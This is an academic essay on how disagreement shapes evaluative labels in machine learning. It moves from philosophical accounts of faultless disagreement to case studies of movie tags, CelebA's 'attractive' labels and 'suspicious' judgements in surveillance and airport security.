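One repair is to say that the people in a conversation share a standard, which they adjust as they talk. Ana and Ben would then be making conflicting claims about the same standard. MacFarlane replies that people can disagree without being in the same conversation. An adult who overhears ten-year-olds calling knock-knock jokes funny may think they are wrong without speaking to them.

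Raters who work alone aren't in a conversation either, but their instructions could give them a common standard. If the instructions tell them to mark whatever would offend most users of the site, Ana and Ben are answering one factual question, and at most one of them is right. But they are no longer saying whether they find the joke offensive themselves. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, illustrates the difference between the two questions with the example of a roller coaster. If Mary has ridden it and disliked it, John will not convince her that it is fun by showing her survey results.

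### Relativism about truth

*Relativists* keep the first step and change the fourth. Kölbel proposes that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true in one's own perspective, where a perspective is a function that assigns truth values to propositions. On this view, Ana and Ben believe contradictory things about the joke, but each belief is true in its holder's perspective. Lasersohn develops a similar idea formally. Semanticists already evaluate a sentence's content at a possible world and a time, and Lasersohn adds a third index for the individual whose tastes count.

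This doesn't make every answer acceptable. On Kölbel's account, the rules for using a concept limit which perspective a person can have. For example, someone who regularly finds anchovies disgusting may be unable to have a perspective in which anchovies are tasty. Similarly, Ben could be mistaken about the joke if jokes of this kind regularly offend him.

It is unclear whether relativism preserves the disagreement that contextualism loses, as it was meant to. MacFarlane points out that one person can accept a proposition and another reject it without the two disagreeing. If one person says "Joe is sitting" at 2 p.m. and another denies it at 3 p.m., they may be talking about a single proposition whose truth varies with time, and both may be right. In later comments on Baghramian and Coliva's *Relativism*, he makes the accuracy of an assertion depend on who is assessing it. By Ana's standard,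 her label is accurate and Ben's is not, and by Ben's standard the reverse is true. Both can therefore agree that the two labels are never accurate together, whereas the two claims about Joe can be.

When two people label a case differently and neither is mistaken, their labels still conflict, but the conflict may not require either person to reconsider. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either person to revise a belief, whereas ordinary disagreements sometimes do. Dreier's *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (2009) argues that relativism does not solve the problem of disagreement as promised. According to Wright, most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent.

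Relativism, which allows both people to be right, suits some words better than others. In *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Sodoma (2021) notes that some moral relativists make moral disagreements always faultless, which leaves them with no "epistemic significance". This would be a small problem for "tasty", since few people expect someone else's dislike of sardines to change their own view, but it is a bigger one for moral words. Lasersohn applied his relativist theory only to words like "fun" and "tasty", and left open whether it covers "good" and "beautiful". If Ana tells Ben that many Scots find jokes about their meanness insulting, he has some reason to reconsider whether the jokes are offensive. In this respect "offensive" is closer to a moral word than to "tasty", and relativism fits it less well than it fits "attractive".

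### Expressivism

*Expressivists* hold that Ana's label expresses disapproval of the joke and Ben's expresses tolerance. Kölbel thinks they face a dilemma. A. J. Ayer held that value statements express feelings and have no logical relations to one another, so nobody can strictly dispute a question of value. On that view, Ana and Ben don't disagree. Simon Blackburn's more sophisticated version lets evaluative judgements contradict one another, so that people can reason with them. But Kölbel can then restate his argument without the word "true". If the joke isn't offensive, it is a mistake to judge that it is, so Ana or Ben has still made a mistake.

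Expressivists can explain disagreement, but the dilemma shows that they can't easily treat it as faultless. Plunkett and Sundell count two people as disagreeing only if they accept things that make rationally incompatible demands, and these can be plans or preferences as well as beliefs. If Ana wants the joke removed and Ben wants it left up, they can't both get what they want. An expressivist who sides with Ana can call Ben mistaken as a way of rejecting his attitude.

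### Disputes about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell propose that many evaluative disputes are *metalinguistic negotiations*, in which people use a word differently and each tacitly argues for their own use. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They know equally well how it tastes, so they are negotiating what should count as spicy, and the result affects whether they add more spice. The cooks differ over a threshold, but people can also negotiate which sense a word should have. Callers to a sports radio programme argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, although they agreed about his speed and his victories.

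A more serious case is the dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. A former US Justice Department definition required pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Two people using different definitions may each say something true in their own terms, but it matters a great deal which definition officials use.

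One objection is that the parties to one of Gallie's disputes may be using one word for two concepts, and would stop arguing if they realised it. Plunkett and Sundell give a reason why they might continue. If a site removes whatever counts as "offensive", Ana and Ben can understand each other's definitions perfectly and still argue about which one the site should use. One definition can also suit a given purpose better than another. In a biology lesson, it makes sense to count a tomato as a fruit, because the botanist's definition picks out a more natural category than the chef's.

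Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that people can have the wrong kind of reason for using a word. She imagines an incompetent art critic who has always refused to praise a fine painter. The painter seduces him, and he then calls her work "beautiful". Using the word serves his interests, but his reason for using it has nothing to do with the work's aesthetic qualities. A company could likewise prefer a narrow use of "offensive" because it would have fewer comments to review, but that is no reason to think the joke is inoffensive. Marques is attacking Sundell's later suggestion that metalinguistic negotiation can account for disputes about taste and beauty in general. Her example doesn't refute the more modest claim that some disputes work this way, but it shows that the participants also need a view about which reasons are relevant.

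### What a single correct label would mean

Each philosophical position gives a different meaning to the single label that a majority vote or an average produces.

| Position | What the correct label is | Whether averaging makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The true answer | Yes, as an estimate, if raters do better than chance and their errors are largely independent |
| Contextualism | There is none until someone specifies a standard | Only as a count of raters whose standards the joke violates |
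| Relativism | One for each perspective | Only as a summary of perspectives, since a majority does not make a label true for everyone |
| Expressivism | The attitude or policy that someone endorses | As a vote, which needs a justification such as fairness |
| Metalinguistic negotiation | The label under the definition that best serves the purpose | Yes among raters who share that definition, but otherwise it mixes concepts |

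The realist case for averaging labels is that raters' independent errors tend to cancel out. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 78% of the time. Shared errors do not cancel out, however. If none of the raters knows that a phrase is a slur, adding a hundred more like them will not help.

The effect of a majority vote also depends on why the raters disagree. Raters who differ only in threshold rank the cases the same way, so the vote applies the middle rater's threshold. That is a reasonable compromise, and the result still measures what they all meant. When raters use a word in different senses, a vote can produce a rule that none of them holds. Suppose three raters are labeling offensive jokes. One marks jokes that demean a group, another marks jokes likely to upset readers, and the third marks obscene jokes. The majority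 label then applies to jokes that fit at least two of these descriptions. A reader who sees the label "offensive" would have no reason to guess that it means this.

### Learning thresholds and senses from data

A developer who wants to treat the two kinds of difference separately has to detect them among thousands of users. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this for tags such as "funny" and "violent". It mainly uses MovieLens, a public dataset in which 138,000 users gave 20 million ratings and 465,000 tags to 27,000 films.

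They first trained a recommender on the ratings alone. It represents each film i by a list of numbers x_i and each user by a similar list, and multiplies the two together (a dot product) to predict the user's rating. The researchers then used the tags to fit a concept activation vector v for "funny" in the space of films. The dot product of v and x_i is the film's funniness score:

s(i) = v · x_i

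The method finds the vector v by comparing films only within each user's collection. A film that a user tagged "funny" should score higher than one she tagged with something else. A strict user and a lenient user who rank films alike therefore support the same vector, whereas pooling their labels would make them seem to contradict each other. Each user u also gets a threshold t_u, and the tag applies to film i for her when the film's score s(i) is at least t_u. The method chooses the threshold that misclassifies the fewest films she has tagged.

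A personal threshold can't help if one user uses "funny" for slapstick and another uses it for dry political satire. To handle this, the method divides users into groups and fits a separate vector to each group. It then moves each user to the group whose vector best ranks her films, refits the vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It increases the number of groups until another one barely improves the fit. The method assigns each user exactly one sense of each tag.

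To check this, Göpfert and colleagues used cases where the senses were known. They simulated 25,000 users and gave one tag three senses. They also merged real MovieLens tags, so that "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" became "monsters", with each user keeping only one of the three meanings. As a control, they added a tag for whether a film came out in an odd or even year. The table shows the share of test pairs that one version of the method ordered correctly, where guessing would get about 50%.

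| Tag | One vector for everyone | Separate vectors for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tag with three senses | 61.5% | 92.2% |
| Simulated tags with one sense | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| "Monsters" (merged) | 71.8% | 89.2% |
| "Funny" (merged from parody, satire and dark humor) | 70.5% | 87.4% |
| "Horror" (genre) | 79.0% | 83.3% |
| Odd or even year | 50.5% | 59.3% |

Separate vectors helped most for tags that really had several senses. The tag for year of release also gained nearly nine points, although it has only one meaning. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that splitting users can improve accuracy through overfitting even when there are no distinct senses. The merged tags gained 17 points or more, which is too much for overfitting alone to explain.

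They also used a dataset in which 100 raters compared films they had seen with a reference film. The raters said whether each film was more, less or about equally violent, funny and so on, and the dataset covers 60 such attributes. When they trained vectors on 80 of the raters and tested them on the other 20, using separate senses raised the rank correlation from 0.52 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The method found about four senses per attribute on average, so each sense was based on roughly 20 people. In another test, vectors learned from MovieLens tags predicted the raters' comparisons with a correlation of 0.20, or 0.39 with separate senses. For this test, the researchers gave each rater the sense that best matched that rater's own comparisons. Choosing the best of several vectors this way would raise the score somewhat even if the senses were spurious.

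Comparisons like these don't show where a rater draws the line, so they test senses, not personal thresholds. In a simulation where users had different thresholds, the within-user comparisons ordered 96% of pairs correctly. But real users apply few tags, and Göpfert and colleagues expected individual thresholds to be noisy. They suggested refining the thresholds by asking a user about well-chosen films, such as whether she considers a particular film violent, but left this to future work.

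All of this concerns preferences in film recommendation. The method finds concepts in a space learned from ratings, so it can find only properties that help to predict what people like. That is why it failed on odd and even years, and it could also miss a morally important property of jokes that has little to do with who enjoys them. It also can't distinguish differences in what people mean by a word from differences in their values, because its only evidence is how people order things. If Ana and Ben both took "offensive" to mean "demeaning to a group" but disagreed about what demeans people, the method could put them in different groups and record two senses of the word.

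## Attractiveness in images of faces

People disagree about which faces are attractive, but a yes-or-no label on a photograph can record only one answer. Many such labels in machine learning come from CelebA, a dataset that Liu and colleagues released in 2015. It contains 202,599 pictures of about 10,000 celebrities, with each picture labeled for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "eyeglasses", "oval face" and "attractive". Researchers train face classifiers on it, use it to test models for bias, and take ready-made concepts from it for concept bottleneck models.

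Outsiders know very little about where CelebA's labels came from. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) quotes the creators' only description of the process, one sentence that credits "a professional labeling company". It does not name the company, give its instructions, or explain what happened when two workers disagreed. Readers therefore cannot check how "attractive" was defined in practice when the images were labeled.

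### Agreement between annotators and between duplicates

Wu and colleagues tested the labels in two ways. First, two annotators independently judged all 40 attributes on 1,000 random CelebA images. Second, the researchers looked for duplicates, where the same picture of a face appears twice with, for example, different brightness. They used a face recognition model to find possible pairs and checked them by hand, which left 5,068 pairs. If the company had labelled consistently, both copies would have the same labels. The last column of the table shows the conflicts between duplicates converted to kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

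| Attribute | Images on which two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with conflicting labels (of 5,068) | Kappa between duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.995 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.90 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.81 |
| Oval face | 466 | 535 | 0.71 |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | 0.58 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.86 |

The two annotators agreed about "attractive" on 623 images of 1,000. If each of them said yes half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and

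κ = (0.623 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.25

The even split is an assumption, because Wu and colleagues report only the number of disagreements. Suppose instead that one annotator said yes to 300 faces, and the other said yes to those 300 and 377 more. Kappa would be about 0.34, and a difference in threshold would explain every disagreement. The count of 377 can't show whether the annotators had different tastes or one was stricter.

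The annotators' three disagreements about eyeglasses all involved glasses pushed up onto someone's head. Agreement was lower on "high cheekbones", "pointy nose" and "oval face" than on "attractive", and Wu and colleagues describe it as essentially random for those three labels. Few people have strong feelings about who has an oval face, so low agreement alone doesn't show that a concept is value-laden. A label can also be controversial despite high agreement. The annotators differed on "male" for only 23 images, but the label records how a stranger sorts a face into one of two categories, and the person in the photograph may reject the result.

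The labels on CelebA's duplicate images agree much more closely than the two annotators' labels did. The same worker may have labelled both copies, or the company's staff may have shared a rule. The gap is widest for "high cheekbones", where the annotators agreed no better than chance but the duplicates' labels reach a kappa of 0.86. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between that label and "smiling", so the company's workers may have marked cheeks raised by a smile, while the later annotators looked for bone structure. If so, the labels consistently mark something other than what many readers would take "high cheekbones" to mean.

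Wu and colleagues then estimated error rates, but only for the 12 attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. About 43% of the faces labeled "bald" were not bald. For "mouth slightly open", they wrote a detailed definition that covers cases such as a cigarette between the lips, rechecked 60,858 images by hand, and trained a more accurate classifier on the corrected labels. To correct the "attractive" labels in the same way, someone would first have to write down a standard of beauty.

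### "Attractive" as a benchmark concept

Concept bottleneck research still uses "attractive" as an attribute. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their concept embedding models on the eight CelebA attributes with the most even split between yes and no. They gave the model six of these as concepts and had it predict which of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of all eight applied to each image. They did not name the eight, but *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) ranks "attractive" as the most balanced attribute, one percentage point from an even split. It must therefore be among the eight, and is very probably one of the six concepts.

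Later papers are more explicit about using "attractive" as a concept. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), built image generators that let a user change a concept to get a new face. The appendix lists "attractive" among eight balanced concepts, next to "smiling", "male" and "wearing lipstick". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists 39 CelebA concepts, including "attractive" but not "male". *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses "attractive" too, and adds an invented hiring task to study bias. The task's deliberately biased rule favours people labelled "attractive" or labelled both "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick".

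*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the 40 attributes by how much information they carry about the model's task, and "attractive" again comes first, with a score of 0.6928. The score looks like an artefact, because the label seems to be part of the task it is supposed to help predict, as it is in the 256 classes of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The information that a yes-or-no label shares with anything else can't exceed the label's own entropy, which is at most ln 2, or 0.6931, for an even split. CelebA's "attractive" label is split almost evenly, and its entropy is about 0.6928, the same as the score.

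Using the company's labels affects what an intervention test can measure. A simulated user "corrects" the concept to the company's label, and the target answer contains the same label, so the correction can only move the model closer to that answer. A real user who disagreed with the company would lower the model's measured accuracy, even if she had judged the face carefully.

In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a model to link each concept to the region of the image where it appears, such as the mouth for "smiling". They drop "attractive" and "male" from the concepts, perhaps because neither has a region of its own, but keep both in the classes the model predicts. Users therefore see no score for attractiveness, although the company's judgement of it still helps to decide which answer is correct.

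### What standard the labels follow

The labels have clear patterns even without instructions to explain them. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that 67.9% of the images labelled female in CelebA's training set are also labelled attractive, against 27.9% of those labelled male. Park and He asked whether the same features are labelled attractive in both sexes. They sorted the other 39 attributes into groups that tend to occur together and assigned each image to the group it fitted best. One group combines youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling, and another combines grey hair, baldness, facial hair, a double chin and neckties.

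| Best-fitting bundle | Women labelled attractive | Men labelled attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up, jewellery, smiling | 75% | 28% |
| Ageing, facial hair, heavier build, neckties | 6% | 10% |

Women are labeled attractive more often than men overall, but they lose the label more completely when they look older or less conventionally feminine. Few women fall into this second group, and the images differ in many ways at once, so the figures do not isolate the effect of age or any other single feature. Still, they make it hard to treat "attractive: no" as a neutral fact about a face.

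Park and He also trained a classifier to predict the "attractive" label using only the other 39 labels. Its predictions matched the label 79% of the time, whereas the two annotators in the earlier audit agreed on only 62% of faces. The two figures measure different things, but together they show how a model can learn a labelling company's standard quite well even when people do not share one.

Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, asked LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that answers questions about pictures, for a yes or no on each attribute in 1,000 CelebA images. Its answers matched CelebA's on 970 images for "eyeglasses" but only 591 for "attractive". Two reviewers then judged the images in dispute. On "attractive" they sided with CelebA's label 298 times and with the model 111 times, although across all 40 attributes they favoured each side equally often.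 The reviewers' tastes were evidently closer to the company's than to the model's. For "eyeglasses", a result like this would be evidence that the model was wrong, but for "attractive" it may only show that the model applies a different standard.

Lu and Zhong class "attractive" as subjective, but still suggest that models could replace one or more human sources of labels at under 1% of the cost. Some systems already use models this way. For example, Kulkarni and colleagues can train their concepts without human labels by giving only the concept names to CLIP, a model that matches images to text. "Attractive" then means whatever CLIP has learned to associate with the word from internet captions.

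Changing the labels used to train an attractiveness rater can reverse what an audit finds about sex bias in an image generator, even when both raters are reasonable choices. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) scored 51,300 faces from 27 image generators with three automatic raters, each trained on a different dataset. The raters' scores correlated at only 0.41 to 0.51. The rater trained on SCUT-FBP5500 gave slightly higher scores to faces from prompts for men. The rater trained on MEBeauty scored faces from prompts for women higher by almost a full standard deviation, and the one trained on CelebA did so by about half as much.

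All three raters put faces generated from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people in the bottom three places. Agreement between independent raters usually makes a measurement more credible, but here it could also come from a prejudice shared by the people behind all three datasets. Alvero and colleagues used photographs of real people to check whether the raters alone were responsible. The gap between White and Black faces was much smaller in these photographs than in generated images, so the generators must have added to it. Alvero and colleagues treat all such scores as measures of particular standards of beauty, not of a true level of beauty.

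Bias tests can also be sensitive to where a classifier separates "attractive" faces from the rest. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on CelebA and used a classifier to compare how often each attribute appears in the training images and in the generated ones. For "attractive", "young" and similar attributes, many images lie near the classifier's cut-off, so a slight shift in the images moves many of them across it. Few images lie near the cut-off for eyeglasses, which most faces clearly do or don't have. The average change in frequency was at least 3.25 percentage points for attributes of the first kind and as low as 0.71 for the others. A report that a generator makes people "more attractive" than its training data may therefore reflect a small change in many borderline faces. Zhang and colleagues also warn that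 CelebA's labels follow the norms of the time and setting in which they were made.

### Shared and private taste

Over decades of collecting ratings of faces, some psychologists have reported that people agree almost perfectly about attractiveness, and others that much of it is a matter of personal taste. Both findings can be true of the same ratings, because the first is usually about averages and the second about individuals.

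Suppose that any two raters' scores for a set of faces correlate at 0.3 on average. Treat each score as the sum of a part that all raters share and a part peculiar to one rater. If the total variance is 1, the shared part has a variance of 0.3 and the peculiar part 0.7. Averaging over k raters leaves the shared part as it was but divides the variance of the peculiar part by k, provided that the peculiar parts are independent. The reliability of the average is the shared part's proportion of the variance that remains:

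R = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/k)

For any mean correlation r, this becomes the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With 50 raters, R is (50 × 0.3) / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 15 / 15.7, or about 0.96. With 10 raters, it is 0.81. If a researcher recruits a second panel of 50 people, its average scores should correlate with the first panel's at about 0.96. This does not mean that nearly everyone agrees, because one new person's scores should correlate with the panel's average at only about 0.54, so the average accounts for less than a third of the variation in that person's scores.

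The inputs are realistic. *Decoding the language of first impressions* reports intraclass correlations, a related measure of agreement between single raters, of 0.26 to 0.44 for ratings of 2,222 faces on traits that include "attractive". Ratings of the beauty of images in general show the same pattern. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, participants' ratings correlated with one another at 0.40 on average, but the average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.976.

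A low correlation between raters can reflect private taste or careless answers. To separate the two, researchers have the same people rate the same faces twice. The judgements a rater repeats are stable, and the part of them that other raters don't share is private taste. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports both kinds of correlation for gender and dominance. When participants rated unfamiliar faces on gender, their first and second ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings at 0.79, so nearly all the stable judgement was shared. For dominance the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so private taste could account for much more of the stable judgement.

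Johannes Hönekopp applied this approach to attractiveness in 2006. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that he found only about half of the stable variation in ratings was shared among raters, and that the proportion depended considerably on how varied the faces were. If a set ranges from very plain people to film stars, even raters with different tastes will agree on many comparisons. CelebA contains only celebrities, many of whom owe their careers partly to their looks, so private taste may well matter more there than in a sample of the general public.

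Correlations also don't reflect how generous each rater is overall. *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness* analyses 134,942 ratings and reports that raters' general levels varied more (a standard deviation of 15 points) than faces did (9 points). These differences affect yes-or-no labels, so the two CelebA annotators may have had more similar tastes than their kappa suggests.

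The same mixture of agreement and difference appears across cultures. *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* compares ratings of women's attractiveness from several countries. On average, the correlation between ratings was 0.13 higher within a country than between countries. Frequent use of social media made no clear difference. Raters tended to find older and more distinctive faces less attractive, and these effects were mostly stable across cultures.

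In *Cross-cultural perception of strength, attractiveness, aggressiveness and helpfulness of Maasai male faces*, people from six populations judged the attractiveness of portraits representing Maasai men with weak, medium and strong handgrips. All six groups ranked the weak-grip portrait last. Tanzanians preferred the strong-grip portrait, while the Chinese, Czech, Mexican, Pakistani and Russian raters preferred the medium one. The three automatic raters also agreed on the bottom of their ranking and differed about the top. A labelling company using raters from only one of the other five countries would have produced consistent labels that Tanzanian users had reason to dispute.

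*Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* builds a separate model of an attractive face for each of 80 participants. The models differed between cultures and between people within the same culture. Replacing one global "attractive" score with a score for each country would therefore help some users but still leave out much of the individual variation.

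### What an edit to "attractive" also changes

Image generators represent a face as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. Researchers can often find a direction in that space that corresponds to a named attribute. Moving the point in that direction should change only that attribute, but attributes that tend to occur together in the training photographs are often *entangled*, so changing one changes the others.

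*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) measured this for five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The directions for gender and eyeglasses had a cosine similarity of 0.52. With directions of length 1, a step of one unit towards "eyeglasses" is thus also a step of about half a unit along the gender direction. Adding glasses to a face changed its apparent age and sex as well. The remedy is to subtract the unwanted part. If n₁ is the direction for eyeglasses and n₂ the direction for gender, the corrected direction is

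n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

which has no component along n₂. After a correction for both age and gender, the researchers could add glasses and leave the rest of the face alone.

"Attractive" was not among those five attributes. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited it and CelebA's other 39 attributes on 100 faces to measure how the edits affected preference models, which predict which image a person would choose. They did not measure what else each edit changed, and they acknowledge that editing "attractive" may also have altered correlated attributes. Its side effects on age, sex, make-up and skin therefore have to be estimated from less direct evidence.

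In the same study, the strength of the "attractive" edit predicted the score best of all 40 attributes for four of the five preference models, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.68. Optimising an image for such a score should push the face towards whatever the model treats as attractive. Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 generated faces in this way and used a classifier to label their sex, age group and race before and after. Most kept their apparent sex, but 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face white before and after, so this test could not show an effect on race. When the researchers instead trained a generator of celebrity faces on another preference score, faces that the classifier had labelled non-white often became white.

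Prompts produce similar differences. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found that the image generator Stable Diffusion made attractive faces look younger than unattractive ones, particularly among women. The average attractive face was smiling or calm, and the average unattractive face looked more severe. But a prompt lets the model create a new person, so it may change more than an edit to an existing face would.

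If an engineer subtracts age, sex, make-up and skin tone from an "attractive" direction, it is unclear what should remain, because people find faces attractive partly for those features. An "eyeglasses" direction doesn't have this problem, since glasses are objects that a person of any age or sex can wear. Alvero and colleagues faced a statistical version of the problem when they adjusted their CelebA-based attractiveness scores for 38 other facial attributes, age, skin lightness and a few other measures. The gap between White and Black faces fell from 0.17 standard deviations to zero, but they were cautious about this result because the attributes came from the same model as the score and may have absorbed the attractiveness signal itself.

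Whoever decides which attributes to hold fixed therefore also decides what the edited concept means. If a user asks for a more attractive portrait of herself and the system makes her look ten years younger, an engineer who believes that beauty has nothing to do with youth will call this a side effect, even though youth is a large part of attractiveness under CelebA's labels.

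## Suspiciousness in surveillance and policing

Calling a man suspicious involves guessing at something the observer can't see, such as what he means to do next, and the guess depends on what the observer already knows. This differs from calling a face attractive, which is a response to the face itself.

Suppose a guard at a railway station watches a man walk slowly along the luggage racks, looking at each suitcase and glancing at the staff. She has reason to suspect him. Then a colleague tells her that the man has reported a lost suitcase, and her suspicion ends, although he is behaving as before. Her suspicion was still reasonable, because people can have good grounds for suspecting someone innocent. "Suspicious" therefore describes the observer's grounds as much as the person observed. A dataset that labels a clip of the man "suspicious: yes" leaves out the observer and her grounds. Anyone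 who later checks the label must decide whether the man's innocence makes it wrong, or whether only poor grounds for suspicion would.

### Suspicious, anomalous, prohibited and dangerous

Surveillance systems often use "suspicious" interchangeably with three other words, but in the same station at 8:30 a.m., each of the four can apply without the others.

| What happens | The only label that fits | How to settle a dispute about it |
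|---|---|---|
| A woman carries a harp across the concourse | Anomalous (statistically rare) | Count how often it happens |
| Commuters leave through an entrance-only door, as hundreds do every day | Prohibited | Read the station's rules |
| Passengers fill a platform to its edge, as they do every rush hour | Dangerous | Estimate how likely and how serious an injury is |
| A man looks over the suitcases, as people who have lost one often do | Suspicious | Examine what the observer saw and knew |

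If a system that detects rare events labels its alerts "suspicious", it presents people as suspects merely for doing something unusual. Research datasets make this mistake easy. In the UCSD pedestrian dataset, a long-used benchmark filmed above campus walkways, people walking are normal, and the "abnormal" events include cyclists, skaters and a few people in wheelchairs. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) introduced a dataset of 1,900 videos covering 13 kinds of "anomaly", which include robbery and shoplifting but also road accidents and arrests. Several annotators marked when each event in the test videos began and ended, and the researchers averaged the times, so the final labels don't show whether the annotators disagreed.

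### Specific and articulable facts

One remedy is to require observers to state what they saw. American police have had to do this since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In 1963 a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, noticed two men on a street corner. Citizendium's *Terry v. Ohio* recounts that they took turns walking past the same shop window, about a dozen times in total, and then talked to a third man. McFadden stopped the men, patted them down and found guns. He testified that he couldn't say exactly what had first drawn his eye. The court upheld the search, by eight votes to one, because he could describe what he saw next. An officer must be able to justify the intrusion with "specific and articulable facts" and rational inferences from them, rather than a hunch.

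This test suits a concept that depends on the observer's grounds, because it lets a judge who wasn't there examine those grounds. It doesn't reduce suspicion to a description, so it doesn't assume that description and evaluation can be separated. The court accepted that each of the men's acts might have been innocent on its own. McFadden concluded that they were planning a robbery partly because he had spent decades watching for thieves in that part of the city. Someone with different experience could accept every fact he reported and still think the men were waiting for a friend.

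Some facts that courts accept also contain judgements. According to a summary of *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) on PolicyRisk, an online reference site, running from the police unprovoked in a "high-crime area" contributes to reasonable suspicion. Whether an area counts as high-crime depends partly on where the police have looked for crime before. The same act can therefore count against a person in one district and not in another.

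### Nextdoor's reporting form

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, tried to get similar discipline from its users. Splinter's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%* describes earlier reporting that users were calling people "suspicious" seemingly because of their skin colour. The company developed a new form with help from Oakland officials and local groups, including Neighbors for Racial Justice, whose role it acknowledged in April 2016 (Nextdoor, 2016). According to MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor moves to block racial profiling online* (2016), a user who mentioned race also had to give two physical details, such as shoes or a haircut. Other prompts encouraged users to consider whether what they had seen was really suspicious.

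In August, Nextdoor (2016) announced that the most effective combination of forms had cut posts containing racial profiling by 75% in its test markets, and that the changes were live in all 110,000 of its US neighbourhoods. The company calculated this figure itself for the best of several versions, using a definition of profiling it had worked out with community members, police and outside experts. Interpreting the figure requires knowing who classified the posts and how often they agreed. The Daily Dot adds that users abandoned 50% more of the posts they started. If the 75% refers to the number of posts, some of the fall may come from people who gave up, including people with something worth reporting.

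The rule about physical details matters because it makes neighbours less likely to confuse one black man with another, but it doesn't address what makes someone suspicious. A post about a black man in a grey hoodie and white trainers who is walking slowly satisfies the rule, even though it gives neighbours no reason to suspect him. The prompts do address the user's reasons, but she answers them by her own standard of what is suspicious.

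### Behaviour detection at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gave its officers a list of suspicious signs, each worth a certain number of points. By 2012 the programme, known as SPOT, had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had cost some $900 million since 2007. The fullest public assessment is *Aviation Security* (2013), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

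Officers learned 94 indicators, including signs of stress, fear and deception. They typically watched a passenger for less than 30 seconds and added up points for the signs they noticed. A passenger who reached a set total had to undergo a search and a casual-seeming conversation. At a higher total, the officers called the police. The signs had to stand out from normal conditions at the checkpoint, so the officers were partly judging what was anomalous there. Unlike a dozen walks past a window, stress and deception can't be observed directly. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some behaviours differently.

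GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who relied on behavioural cues were right about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To see how little this helps, suppose that officers judge liars and truthful passengers equally well. They would flag 54% of the liars and 46% of everyone else, so a flag would multiply the odds that a passenger is lying by

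0.54 / 0.46 ≈ 1.17

If one passenger in 10,000 is hiding something serious, the same would be true of about one flagged passenger in 8,500.

A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. GAO found that the comparison was biased in SPOT's favour. Officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers selected for their behaviour also began the search with points against them, so they more easily reached the total at which officers called the police, and only passengers who met the police could be arrested. Many of the arrests were for outstanding warrants, drunkenness or suspected illegal entry. These outcomes may show that a passenger had a reason to be nervous, but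 they are weak evidence of danger to an aircraft. The department disputed GAO's analysis and rejected its recommendation to limit funding.

GAO also describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, which more directly tested why officers selected passengers. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to face further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the first result came more from profiling than from observing behaviour. A list of behaviours evidently doesn't ensure that officers respond to behaviour.

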